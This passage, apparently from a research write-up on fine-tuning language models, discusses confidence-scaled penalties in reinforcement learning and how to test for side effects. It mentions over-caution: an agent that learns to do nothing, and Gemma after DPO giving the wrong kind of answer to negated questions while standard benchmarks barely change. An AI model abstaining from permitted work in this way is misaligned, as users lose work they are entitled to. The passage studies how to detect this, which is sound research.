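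A good argument for scaling the correction to the strength of the habit is that the average penalty in reinforcement learning shrinks as a default approaches certainty. ALiT's results are consistent with this, but they don't isolate the benefit of scaling by confidence, because none of the methods it was compared with used the model's own shift as a target. Tang and colleagues provide some independent support. Their method gives extra weight to likely tokens in wrong attempts and unlikely tokens in correct ones, and it improved results on five reasoning benchmarks. They gradually reduced the extra weight because keeping it high for too long made training collapse.

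Developers also need to test for over-caution and other side effects on tasks close to the ones they trained on. *AgentAbstain*'s paired tasks would reveal an agent that had simply learned to do nothing, but general benchmarks probably would not. After DPO, more than half of Gemma's answers to the negated questions were of the wrong kind, yet its average score on four standard tests of general ability fell only from 78.0% to 77.4%.
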